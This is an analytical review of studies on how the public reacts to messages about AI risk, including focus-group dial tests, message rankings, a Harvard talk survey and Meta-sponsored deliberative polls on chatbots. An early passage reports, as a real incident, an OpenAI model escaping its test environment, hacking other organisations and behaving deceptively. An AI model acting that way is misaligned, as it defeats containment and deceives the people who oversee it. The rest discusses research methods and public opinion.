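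Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in the summer of 2026, in which the company tested a script on conservative and liberal men and women and tracked their reactions with dials. The script began with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risk and finally to regulation. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

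For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, many were horrified, and they no longer saw catastrophic risk as implausible scaremongering. Hearing about present harms first evidently did not prevent people from taking catastrophe seriously. It may have helped or hindered a little, but Engagious had no group that heard about catastrophe alone, so it could not tell. Engagious also changed the script in other ways, such as by admitting that the risk sounded like science fiction.

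Even clear findings about present harms would not show what happens when people learn about AI's current limitations. A headline about a convincing deepfake describes AI that works well enough to hurt someone, so it gives readers no reason to doubt that later systems could be powerful, but a lesson about a court case that AI invented might give them one. All of these experiments varied what people read about AI's harms or benefits, and none isolated the effect of learning about its weaknesses.

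### Belief and willingness to act

Campaigners have studied which AI dangers make people most likely to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

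Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, though fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had moderate success, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. AI help with such weapons is also a frontier risk, so respondents did care about at least one danger from frontier AI.

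The four researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want stronger policies against AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and were looking for messages that would build public demand for such policies. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they did not set out to belittle extinction risk. But the strategy they argued for depends on the result, and they tested only a few ways of expressing each theme.

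This kind of test measures only how messages rank against one another, so a message that scores low may still motivate people. Suppose a woman's willingness to act, out of 10, is 9 for jobs, 8 for children, 7 for weapons and 6 for extinction. Shown those four messages, she picks extinction as the least motivating, although she might well sign a petition about it. Someone whose willingness is 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same answers but probably sign nothing.

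It also doesn't measure belief. A message could raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10% without mobilising them, because they think a petition could not change the outcome. They may feel differently about a threat to their own job. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about loss of control, so concern can be widespread even when willingness to act on it is low.

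Their own explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers outside their experience. Some of this could reduce belief as well as action, since people can avoid a frightening thought by deciding it is false. But they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI, and they did not ask respondents how likely they thought extinction was.

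Extinction's low ranking seems fairly robust. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a preregistered trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms after reading about each. Extinction came last there too, with 14 points out of 100. The strong result for jobs may be less solid than it looks. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues heard from people who cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw political action as the answer, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

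Democratic oversight may not require people to be motivated by the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help reduce catastrophic risk. They concede that a campaign built on this anger might instead end with age limits for chatbots, which would do little to prevent loss of control.

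Engagious found that its participants supported six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for a rule on frontier models is therefore poor evidence that people have thought about frontier risk.

Institutions could still be distracted even if voters are not, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding and regulators' attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi leave open. Mowshowitz quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once accepted the distraction argument and now says he was wrong. Narayanan thinks AI safety and AI ethics groups have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order. Mowshowitz, who like Narayanan offers no measurements, thinks the opposite harm has occurred,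 because hostility to AI ethics in the Trump administration has spread to the word "safety" and made officials harder to reach about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues have some data on public attention from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025, when news of a teenager's suicide caused a far larger rise in searches for "AI suicide". They treat the smaller rise as a side effect of the larger one. If they are right, a present harm drew some attention towards extinction, although a single episode is weak evidence.

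### How much a few minutes of reading can show

Survey experiments usually capture first reactions rather than lasting opinions, and this weakness matters more for some of these claims than for others.

For the claim that extinction headlines distract readers, a short exposure is fairly realistic, because many people meet AI news as headlines. In real life, though, they meet it repeatedly. Suppose that each week's headlines shift a rating by *e* points and that a fraction *r* of any shift survives until the following week. The total shift then approaches:

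e + er + er² + … = e / (1 − r)

If half of each shift lasts from one week to the next, the total is twice the effect of one week. The June experiment could not rule out a fall of 0.18 points, which would grow to 0.36, or to 0.90 if four fifths lasted each week. A true effect of zero would stay at zero. People probably get used to repeated warnings, so these totals may be too high. Still, a single reading can rule out a large immediate distraction effect much more convincingly than a small one that builds up over years.

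The message test depends less on whether opinions last, because it measured what people said would move them to act. People may not do what they say, so real petitions would be a better test. Hoes and Gilardi asked their participants about a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, about AI policy, but did not report the answers in their article.

First reactions are least informative in the experiment with the mock news articles. Participants read a one-sided text and then answered questions about the topics it covered, so they may have relied on what they had just read or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In an earlier American experiment, one-sentence messages barely changed opinion. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% after a positive message and 55% after a negative one. The longer articles had larger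 effects, but that doesn't show that the effects last longer.

Still, reading about AI does not always change people's views. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, reading that human-level AI might arrive within years left people's policy preferences essentially unchanged.

People who learn more about AI might also come to see the two concerns as competing. Another reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested that the concerns may coexist only in people with a superficial interest in AI, since committed members of either camp can be very dismissive of the other. If so, students who spend days studying present harms could start to see talk of extinction as a distraction, even though people who read five headlines about extinction did not lose interest in present harms.

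## Telling people that advanced AI is near or dangerous

Campaigners who want the public to take frontier AI seriously often warn that human-level AI will arrive soon, or that more advanced AI could kill everyone. People learn little from these warnings about how today's systems work, but their reactions show how much direct claims about the future change their views. The results of two studies of such warnings seem to conflict. A short text about AI's arrival did not change Americans' policy preferences, while an hour-long event at Harvard University raised its audience's estimates of existential risk.

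### Human-level AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected human-level AI, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and that it could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The control group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how much they worried about losing work, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

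Menon and Zhang expected the shorter timelines to increase demand for retraining and a basic income, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. One reason to expect this is construal level theory, which holds that people picture near events in concrete detail and distant ones in abstract outline. Someone who reads about 2060 may think that the economy will change, while someone who reads about 2026 may think about paying the rent. The concrete thought should be more alarming and so make people want the government to act. Self-interest should have the same effect, since many of the respondents will have retired by 2060.

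According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), shorter timelines for automation generally did not increase people's concern about job loss or their support for a basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a timeline were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies, and their expectations about when automation would come barely changed.

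An effect can appear in the combined groups and not in each one because the combined comparison is more precise. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. Writing σ for the standard deviation of individual answers, the standard errors are:

One timeline against control: σ × √(1/610 + 1/610) = 0.057σ

All timelines against control: σ × √(1/1,830 + 1/610) = 0.047σ

The combined comparison could therefore detect an effect nearly a fifth smaller. Given the results, telling people that advanced AI is near is unlikely to have a large effect, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

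Only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggested to UC Merced that it may have sounded more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, but the experiment did not test how credible people found each forecast. According to ScienceBlog, the worry was about job loss within the next decade. Anyone who took the 2060 forecast literally had a reason to worry less about that period. Participants may have absorbed the general message that AI takes jobs and ignored the date, or the result may be due to chance.

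The gap between worry and policy is easier to believe because earlier research also found it. *No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2022) found that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences. A person can fear for her job and still think a basic income is a bad remedy.

The respondents answered questions about jobs, not frontier risk, and the policies were mostly meant to help workers rather than control AI developers. The results may also be out of date. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. A warning that sounded far-fetched in 2024 might sound more plausible to these workers, or might be nothing new to them.

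### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience.

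Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human values than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and may better understand what people want. The audience heard these objections, but only one guest answered them.

Attendees filled in an anonymous questionnaire before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, analysed the answers of the 89 people whom they could match across both questionnaires. For the main question, attendees estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming, as instructed, that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose one of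 seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoint of each range.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people answered in ranges, so the median could move only in jumps, and a small number of people crossing the 60% line raised it by 20 points. Most people (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

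The changes varied with how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

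The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing. The four groups started with similar estimates, so starting near the top of the scale does not by itself explain why the experts' estimates stayed the same.

The experts' average fall of four points comes from only two of the ten people. If each moved down by one range in the middle of the scale, or 20 points, the group's average would fall by four. Kestin and Soares call the evidence of a downward trend weak. They suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, but two changed answers can't support much of an explanation.

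The differences among the larger groups are more convincing, but attendees described their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a great deal might decide that she had known only "a little" before, so the event could have produced part of the pattern by changing how people described themselves.

### Why the audience may have moved

The attendees were not typical of the public. They had chosen to attend an event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and 93% of the matched attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In polls that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who come to hear an argument may be unusually willing to accept it, but they may also know it well already, which would leave less room for their views to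 change. The Harvard figures therefore don't show whether the general public's views would change more or less than the attendees' did.

Some attendees also dropped out of the data. Of the 129 people who answered beforehand, 40 could not be matched to a second questionnaire. If all 40 kept their original view, the average rise among the 129 would be:

89 × 6.4 / 129 = 4.4 points

The people who dropped out would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise. That seems unlikely, so dropout may have exaggerated the rise but probably does not explain all of it.

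Chance is not a good explanation either. Kestin and Soares compared two hypotheses about the 35 people who moved. One was that moves up and down were equally likely. The other was that the probability of moving up was 29/35, the proportion they had observed:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

The observed moves are about 3,700 times more likely under the second hypothesis than under chance. Choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data makes this ratio as large as possible, but chance would look implausible even after a large reduction.

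However, there was no control group, so it is unclear from the ratio whether attendees responded to good reasons, an engaging speaker or a wish to be polite. Outside news is unlikely to have changed many minds during a one-hour event, but thinking about extinction for an hour might have, whatever the speaker argued. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after the talk, and that anonymity reduces but does not remove this pressure. A second audience that heard an equally able sceptic under the same conditions would have helped to separate these causes.

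The two people on stage also wrote the paper. Soares had a book to defend and leads an organisation that warns of extinction, so he had an interest in the result. That is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, and the paper reports the unflattering ones, including the fall among the experts. But people who were not involved should repeat the event with other speakers before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

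A debate in June 2023 gives some idea of how an audience responds when it hears both sides. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion. The voting system failed at the end and people voted later by email, so the swing may reflect who replied. Still, there was no sign of the rise that followed Soares's talk.

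### Whether an hour persuades where a paragraph does not

It is tempting to conclude from the two main studies that a paragraph is too short to change people's minds about advanced AI and that an hour is enough. But they differ in nearly everything else as well:

| | Information | Length | Audience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline experiment | Experts' date for human-level AI and its effect on jobs | A short text | 2,440 American adults, randomly assigned | More worry about unemployment, same policy preferences |
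| Harvard event | One author's case for extinction risk, with questions | About an hour | 89 matched attendees, no control group | Mean estimate of existential risk up 6.4 points |
| Munk debate | Two speakers on each side | A full debate | People who chose to attend | Three-point swing against the motion |

The studies also measured different things. Menon and Zhang's short text raised worry, at least when they combined the groups, but it did not change support for policies. Kestin and Soares did not ask about any specific policy. Their closest question was whether reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, but someone can strongly agree with that and still oppose every proposed rule for AI companies.

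The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi show that short texts can change how people see AI's risks. Five headlines with brief opening texts were enough to make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Content may explain the difference in results better than length. A date indicates only when something might happen, while a headline or a talk about extinction describes the outcome that the Harvard question asked about.

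Field tested short readings on 111 AI experts, who rated nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after spending less than five minutes reading one of four excerpts. The excerpts included an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

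Field took this as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews. That may be true, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each excerpt, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. The result does fit the Harvard pattern, in which people who knew the arguments well changed least. Perhaps a short text would also have changed the views of the Harvard newcomers, and an hour with Soares would not have changed those of Field's experts.

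Much longer exchanges than the evening at Harvard have failed to produce agreement, which suggests that time alone does not persuade people. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters that rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. The experts thought extinction from AI much more likely than the superforecasters did, and months of debate did not resolve the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute therefore recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants the following spring to find out why the two sides disagreed.

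*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. This suggests that seeing and hearing a speaker adds little, though a live conversation in a full hall could add more. The same research found that persuasive effects shrank substantially within months, whether the persuader was a human or an AI. Kestin and Soares asked their questions again the same evening, so their result could also fade.

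A fair test of length would randomly assign people to read a paragraph or attend an hour-long talk, with the same speaker making the same argument to both groups, and would question everyone again months later. It would need far more than 89 people. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference between the groups needs:

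2 × (2.8 × 30 / 6)² = 392 people in each group

The figure of 2.8 combines the usual 5% threshold for significance with the 80% chance of detection. Asking people for their estimates beforehand would reduce the number of participants needed, but nobody seems to have run such a test on frontier risk.

### Being persuaded and judging better

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that an hour is more persuasive. Suppose that one attendee raises her estimate of existential risk from 50% to 70%. Her squared-distance score, on which lower is better, improves from 0.25 to 0.09 if the catastrophe happens and worsens from 0.25 to 0.49 if it does not. If the true probability is *p*, the old and new estimates are equally good on average when:

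0.09p + 0.49(1 − p) = 0.25, so p = 0.6

She has become more accurate only if the true probability is above 60%. The researchers in the 2023 survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Judged against those figures, the audience started too high and moved further away, but judged against Soares's book, it started too low and improved. The comparison with researchers is only approximate, because the 2023 question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

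That assumption also means that if governments do restrain AI companies, the question will never have an answer, because the situation it describes will not have occurred. A person could also reasonably give 70% if nobody intervenes and 10% overall, because she expects governments to act in time. Her overall estimate would then depend on her view of politics, which the questionnaire did not cover.

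Confidence rose along with the estimates. The share of matched attendees who were very or completely confident in their answer went from 17% before the event to 28% afterwards. Confidence increased most among those who had known only a little beforehand, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. People whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that these attendees had gained clarity and updated their beliefs.

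A fluent speaker can make listeners feel sure of a false conclusion as easily as a true one. A newcomer who learns how much specialists disagree should arguably become less confident in any estimate she holds, including one she heard in a persuasive talk. Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero.

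The larger shift among newcomers also doesn't show whether the argument is sound. A sound argument should change the minds of people who have never heard it, but not of those who have already considered it. A misleading argument would often have the same effect, because people who had considered it would already have seen through it.

A failure to persuade people is just as hard to interpret. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". That stubbornness would have been a mistake if the 2026 forecast had been right. But 2026 is nearly over and AI has not replaced teachers or nurses on a large scale, so respondents who ignored that part of the forecast judged it well.

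The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 short-term questions from the institute's 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Their records therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk, and their failure to persuade each other was not evidence that either group had judged badly.

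The organisers of a public talk on AI risk could use forecasting questions to test whether it improves their audience's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey asked about a measure by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a software task AI can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The best model could then complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. For the end of 2026, the median member of the public predicted 3 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the median superforecaster 3.5. Organisers could put a few dozen such questions to one audience after a talk on AI risk and to a comparable audience after a talk on another subject. Within a year or so, the scores would show whether the first audience had learned to judge AI's progress better. Testing whether it had also become better at judging if developers can control what they build would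 require questions about failures and safeguards, such as how many serious incidents companies will report by a given date.

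## A weekend of learning how chatbots work and fail

On 28 and 29 October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll for Meta. Participants heard arguments for and against each proposal, and the organisers tested their knowledge of chatbots before and after the event. The Harvard audience, by contrast, heard one author for about an hour, and nobody tested what they had learned. The poll was the second Meta Community Forum, one of a series in which members of the public discuss how new technology should behave. The first, in 2022, was about virtual worlds. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and a control group of 1,108.

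### From a survey panel to a video call

The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 adults who had signed up for its online survey panels. A third of them (5,476) said they were interested in taking part. Most of these were invited, and the rest went into the control group. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which reuses the data, the assignment was random and participants were paid.

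| | Forum | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 3,974 | 1,502 |
| Completed | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| Share completing | 38.9% | 73.8% |

Random assignment works only if people stay in their groups. Here 61% of those invited did not take part, compared with 26% of the control group. People who spend a weekend talking about chatbots may well differ from people who only answer a second questionnaire.

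YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the findings apply to those populations. But this weighting can't correct for participants' interest in AI. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while Pew put chatbot use among American adults at 33% in 2024. The two surveys worded their questions differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the forum attracted people who already liked trying new technology.

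Participants received briefing materials that an advisory committee had vetted. These set out 38 policy proposals with arguments for and against each. During the weekend, participants met in small groups by video. Software ran the discussions by queuing speakers, prompting quiet members, stepping in when someone was uncivil and moving the group to the next proposal. Each group then agreed on questions for the experts.

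All the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave. Participants considered, for example, how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, whether it may say offensive things, and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with it. They rated most proposals on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

### Faults were easier to learn than mechanisms

The questionnaires included five factual questions, all of which participants could answer from the briefing materials. These were the percentages of correct answers before and after the weekend:

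| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a hallucination is | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
| What challenges chatbots pose | 23.1 → 26.3 | 30.8 → 43.4 | 33.4 → 46.6 | 51.2 → 63.4 |
| How chatbots can be used | 39.8 → 45.2 | 40.2 → 45.1 | 59.8 → 63.0 | 69.1 → 76.0 |
| How chatbots work | 38.2 → 36.5 | 43.9 → 49.4 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 29.5 → 37.3 |
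| What data language models train on | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |

Participants in all four countries improved most on the question about hallucination. In the United States, the net gain was 15.6 points, about a quarter of the 66% who had not known the answer. On the question about how chatbots work, the American gain was 7.8 points, only about a ninth of those who had not known, and nearly two thirds of participants still got it wrong after a weekend devoted to the subject.

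That weakness matters for frontier risk, because worry about loss of control starts from the way developers train models.

Some of what Americans learned may also have been vocabulary for a problem that most of them already knew about. Before the weekend, only 34.0% could say what a hallucination is, but 73.7% agreed that chatbots may misinterpret questions or give incorrect answers. Afterwards, 73.5% agreed.

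Scores on questions with a single right answer tended to rise where fewer people chose "don't know". Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that participants gained new knowledge and did not necessarily correct false beliefs. A weekend like this may therefore help less with firmly held mistakes, such as the belief among 45% of people in Mishra's data that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

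The report gives control-group results for the policy proposals but not for the factual questions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from seeing the same questions twice or from reading about AI in between. These effects are unlikely to explain a 20-point gain in Germany, but they could account for much of the smaller gains.

### More aware of bias and more favourable

The participants left with a slightly better opinion of AI, which suggests that lessons about its faults don't simply put people off. The share who saw AI's impact as positive rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil. The American change is equivalent to about 18 of the 393 participants.

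The measure is narrower than it sounds because it combines three questions about AI's effect on people's own everyday, work and personal lives, according to a later report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). Someone who finds a chatbot useful for writing letters could count as positive even if she thinks its successors might cause a catastrophe.

The Americans' answers to more specific statements changed unevenly:

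| Statement about AI chatbots | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| They replicate biases in their training data | 57.3% | 69.0% |
| They raise concerns about privacy and data security | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| They increase the spread of fake news | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| They will cost students the ability to think critically | 63.0% | 62.3% |
| They save many companies time and resources | 70.9% | 75.3% |
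| They will make people feel less lonely | 39.9% | 45.6% |

Agreement about bias rose in the other three countries too, by 11.3 points in Spain, 3.9 in Germany and 2.9 in Brazil. Over the same weekend, people became more aware of bias and somewhat more favourable to AI in their own lives. These changes are compatible, because a person who knows what a tool gets wrong can use it with more confidence for everything else.

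But learning about faults probably isn't what made people more favourable. Knowledge of hallucinations rose almost three times as much in Germany as in Brazil, yet the share with a positive view rose by nearly the same amount in both. Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and Chang and colleagues report only totals for each country, so we can't tell whether the people who learned most were also the ones whose views improved.

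Another explanation is that participants tried the technology. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two questionnaires, and it also rose in the other countries. Using a helpful product may have improved their opinion more than the briefing did. Participants rated the event above 8 out of 10, so they may also have felt some goodwill towards its organisers. Without control-group figures for these attitudes, it is impossible to separate the explanations.

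### What remains after subtracting the control group

For the policy proposals, the control group makes a better test possible. One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service even if the users are not informed. American participants' average rating of it fell by 0.965 points, from 5.11 to 4.15. The control group's rating fell too, by 0.368 points, from 5.14 to 4.77. The difference in differences is:

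−0.965 − (−0.368) = −0.597

More than a third of the participants' shift also occurred among people who had received no briefing and joined no discussion. The same subtraction gives quite different results elsewhere:

| | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
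| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

German and American participants shifted by almost the same amount. But the control group shifted about half as much as the German participants, and the remaining difference is too small to rule out chance.

Chang and colleagues made this calculation for 36 questions in each country. At the usual 5% threshold, about two questions per country (36 × 0.05 = 1.8) would seem to show an effect even if the forum had none. Seven questions passed that threshold in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. The total of 30, against about 7 expected by chance, is good evidence that the weekend changed some opinions. The American result is much weaker evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce four or more about one time in ten if the questions were independent.

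The German results are also harder to trust because participants and the control group already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions before the event, compared with one in the United States. One would expect such differences if the people who turned up were unlike those who didn't. The largest German effect was on support for chatbots relying mainly on sources from the user's own country. Support rose by 0.48 points among participants and fell by 0.53 in the control group, so the control group's change accounted for more than half of the apparent effect of deliberating.

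The best-supported change is therefore that the weekend increased opposition in Brazil, Spain and the United States to chatbots using past conversations without users' knowledge. After the weekend, 78% of the American participants favoured chatbots using past conversations if users knew about it and could see and delete their chat history, compared with 34% if users were not informed. Participants could be more positive about AI in their own lives while being stricter about how companies use their conversations.

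It is harder to say which part of the weekend persuaded the participants. *Beyond Polarization* uses the 2023 data only to study overall changes of opinion, because the discussion transcripts could not be matched cleanly to the survey questions.

### An agenda that a company chose

None of the 38 proposals addressed whether a company should build a more capable model, who should test it or who should be able to stop its release. Participants' ratings would not have shown whether they left the weekend convinced that AI threatens humanity or that the idea is absurd. The results are evidence of how people judge chatbot design once they know more about chatbots, but not of whether those people became better or worse at judging frontier risk.

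Meta chose the subject and the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. This kind of sponsorship is fairly common. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

There is little sign that Meta skewed the answers. Independent experts vetted the briefing, and Stanford published results that a company with an interest in personal data might not have wanted, including the opposition to using conversations without users' knowledge. A sponsor has more influence over which questions people discuss than over their answers. Asking how humanlike a chatbot should be presupposes that the chatbot will exist and that its maker will decide what to do with the answer. A participant who wanted an outside body to decide had no proposal to support.

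Company-sponsored forums can reasonably focus on chatbot behaviour, because ordinary users are well placed to judge it and a company can change it without waiting for a new law. Not every forum needs to cover extinction. But when companies pay for much of the public deliberation about AI, questions about their own power may receive less attention than questions about their products.

The purpose of teaching people about AI can also shift. *Understanding AI Adoption* announced a symposium that the Stanford lab planned in July 2026 for industry leaders and researchers, with topics including trust in AI, public AI literacy and obstacles to adopting AI. Greater literacy may lead some people to adopt AI and others to refuse it for good reasons. Those refusals are an obstacle for a company selling AI, even though they may be a sign that the teaching worked for the purpose of democratic oversight.

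### Agents and smart glasses

The third Meta forum, in October 2024, brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss 19 proposals about AI agents. About 1,000 more people were in the control group. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants again wanted transparency and control over their data. In several countries, they also became more positive about AI, but they still found the more technical facts difficult.

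In November 2025, 319 Americans took part in a Meta forum on AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. This briefing did define frontier AI, and the share of participants who could pick out an accurate description of it rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. The other results resembled those of 2023:

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What a hallucination is | 38.4% | 55.0% |
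| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

The last change is too small to distinguish from chance. Two years after the first weekend on chatbots, different participants using new materials again learned terms and faults more easily than how the systems work. This makes it less likely that the 2023 briefing was simply poor. People may never need to understand training in order to discuss what chatbots should be allowed to do.

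The closest this forum's published results come to frontier risk is participants learning what "frontier AI" means. The proposals were about glasses, including whether they should record without a command and who should decide how people use them in public.

The answers to that last question bear on oversight. Support for having no rules in public places fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. Support for letting governments decide rose from 31.6% to 38.9%, but the share with no opinion fell by about as much, and the average rating barely changed. Participants therefore became less supportive of having no rules, but not clearly more supportive of letting governments decide. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab notes that many distrusted the government's motives and competence. Its report compares participants with the control group only before the event, so nobody can repeat the subtraction above for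 these changes.

At the 2025 forum, the share of Americans who saw AI's impact on their lives as positive rose by 9 points, to 47.2%. That was still below the 49.8% who held this view before the 2023 forum. The samples may differ in ways that the weighting missed, but if opinion did fall between the forums, two years of news and experience lowered it by more than a weekend of learning raised it.

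At the Industry-Wide Forum, held in the same month, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how AI agents should behave. Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal started the forum, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, advised the companies and also helped to vet the briefing, along with the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions.

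Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to those with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences rather than infer them from location or language. Neither summary gives percentages or names a decision that the companies changed as a result.

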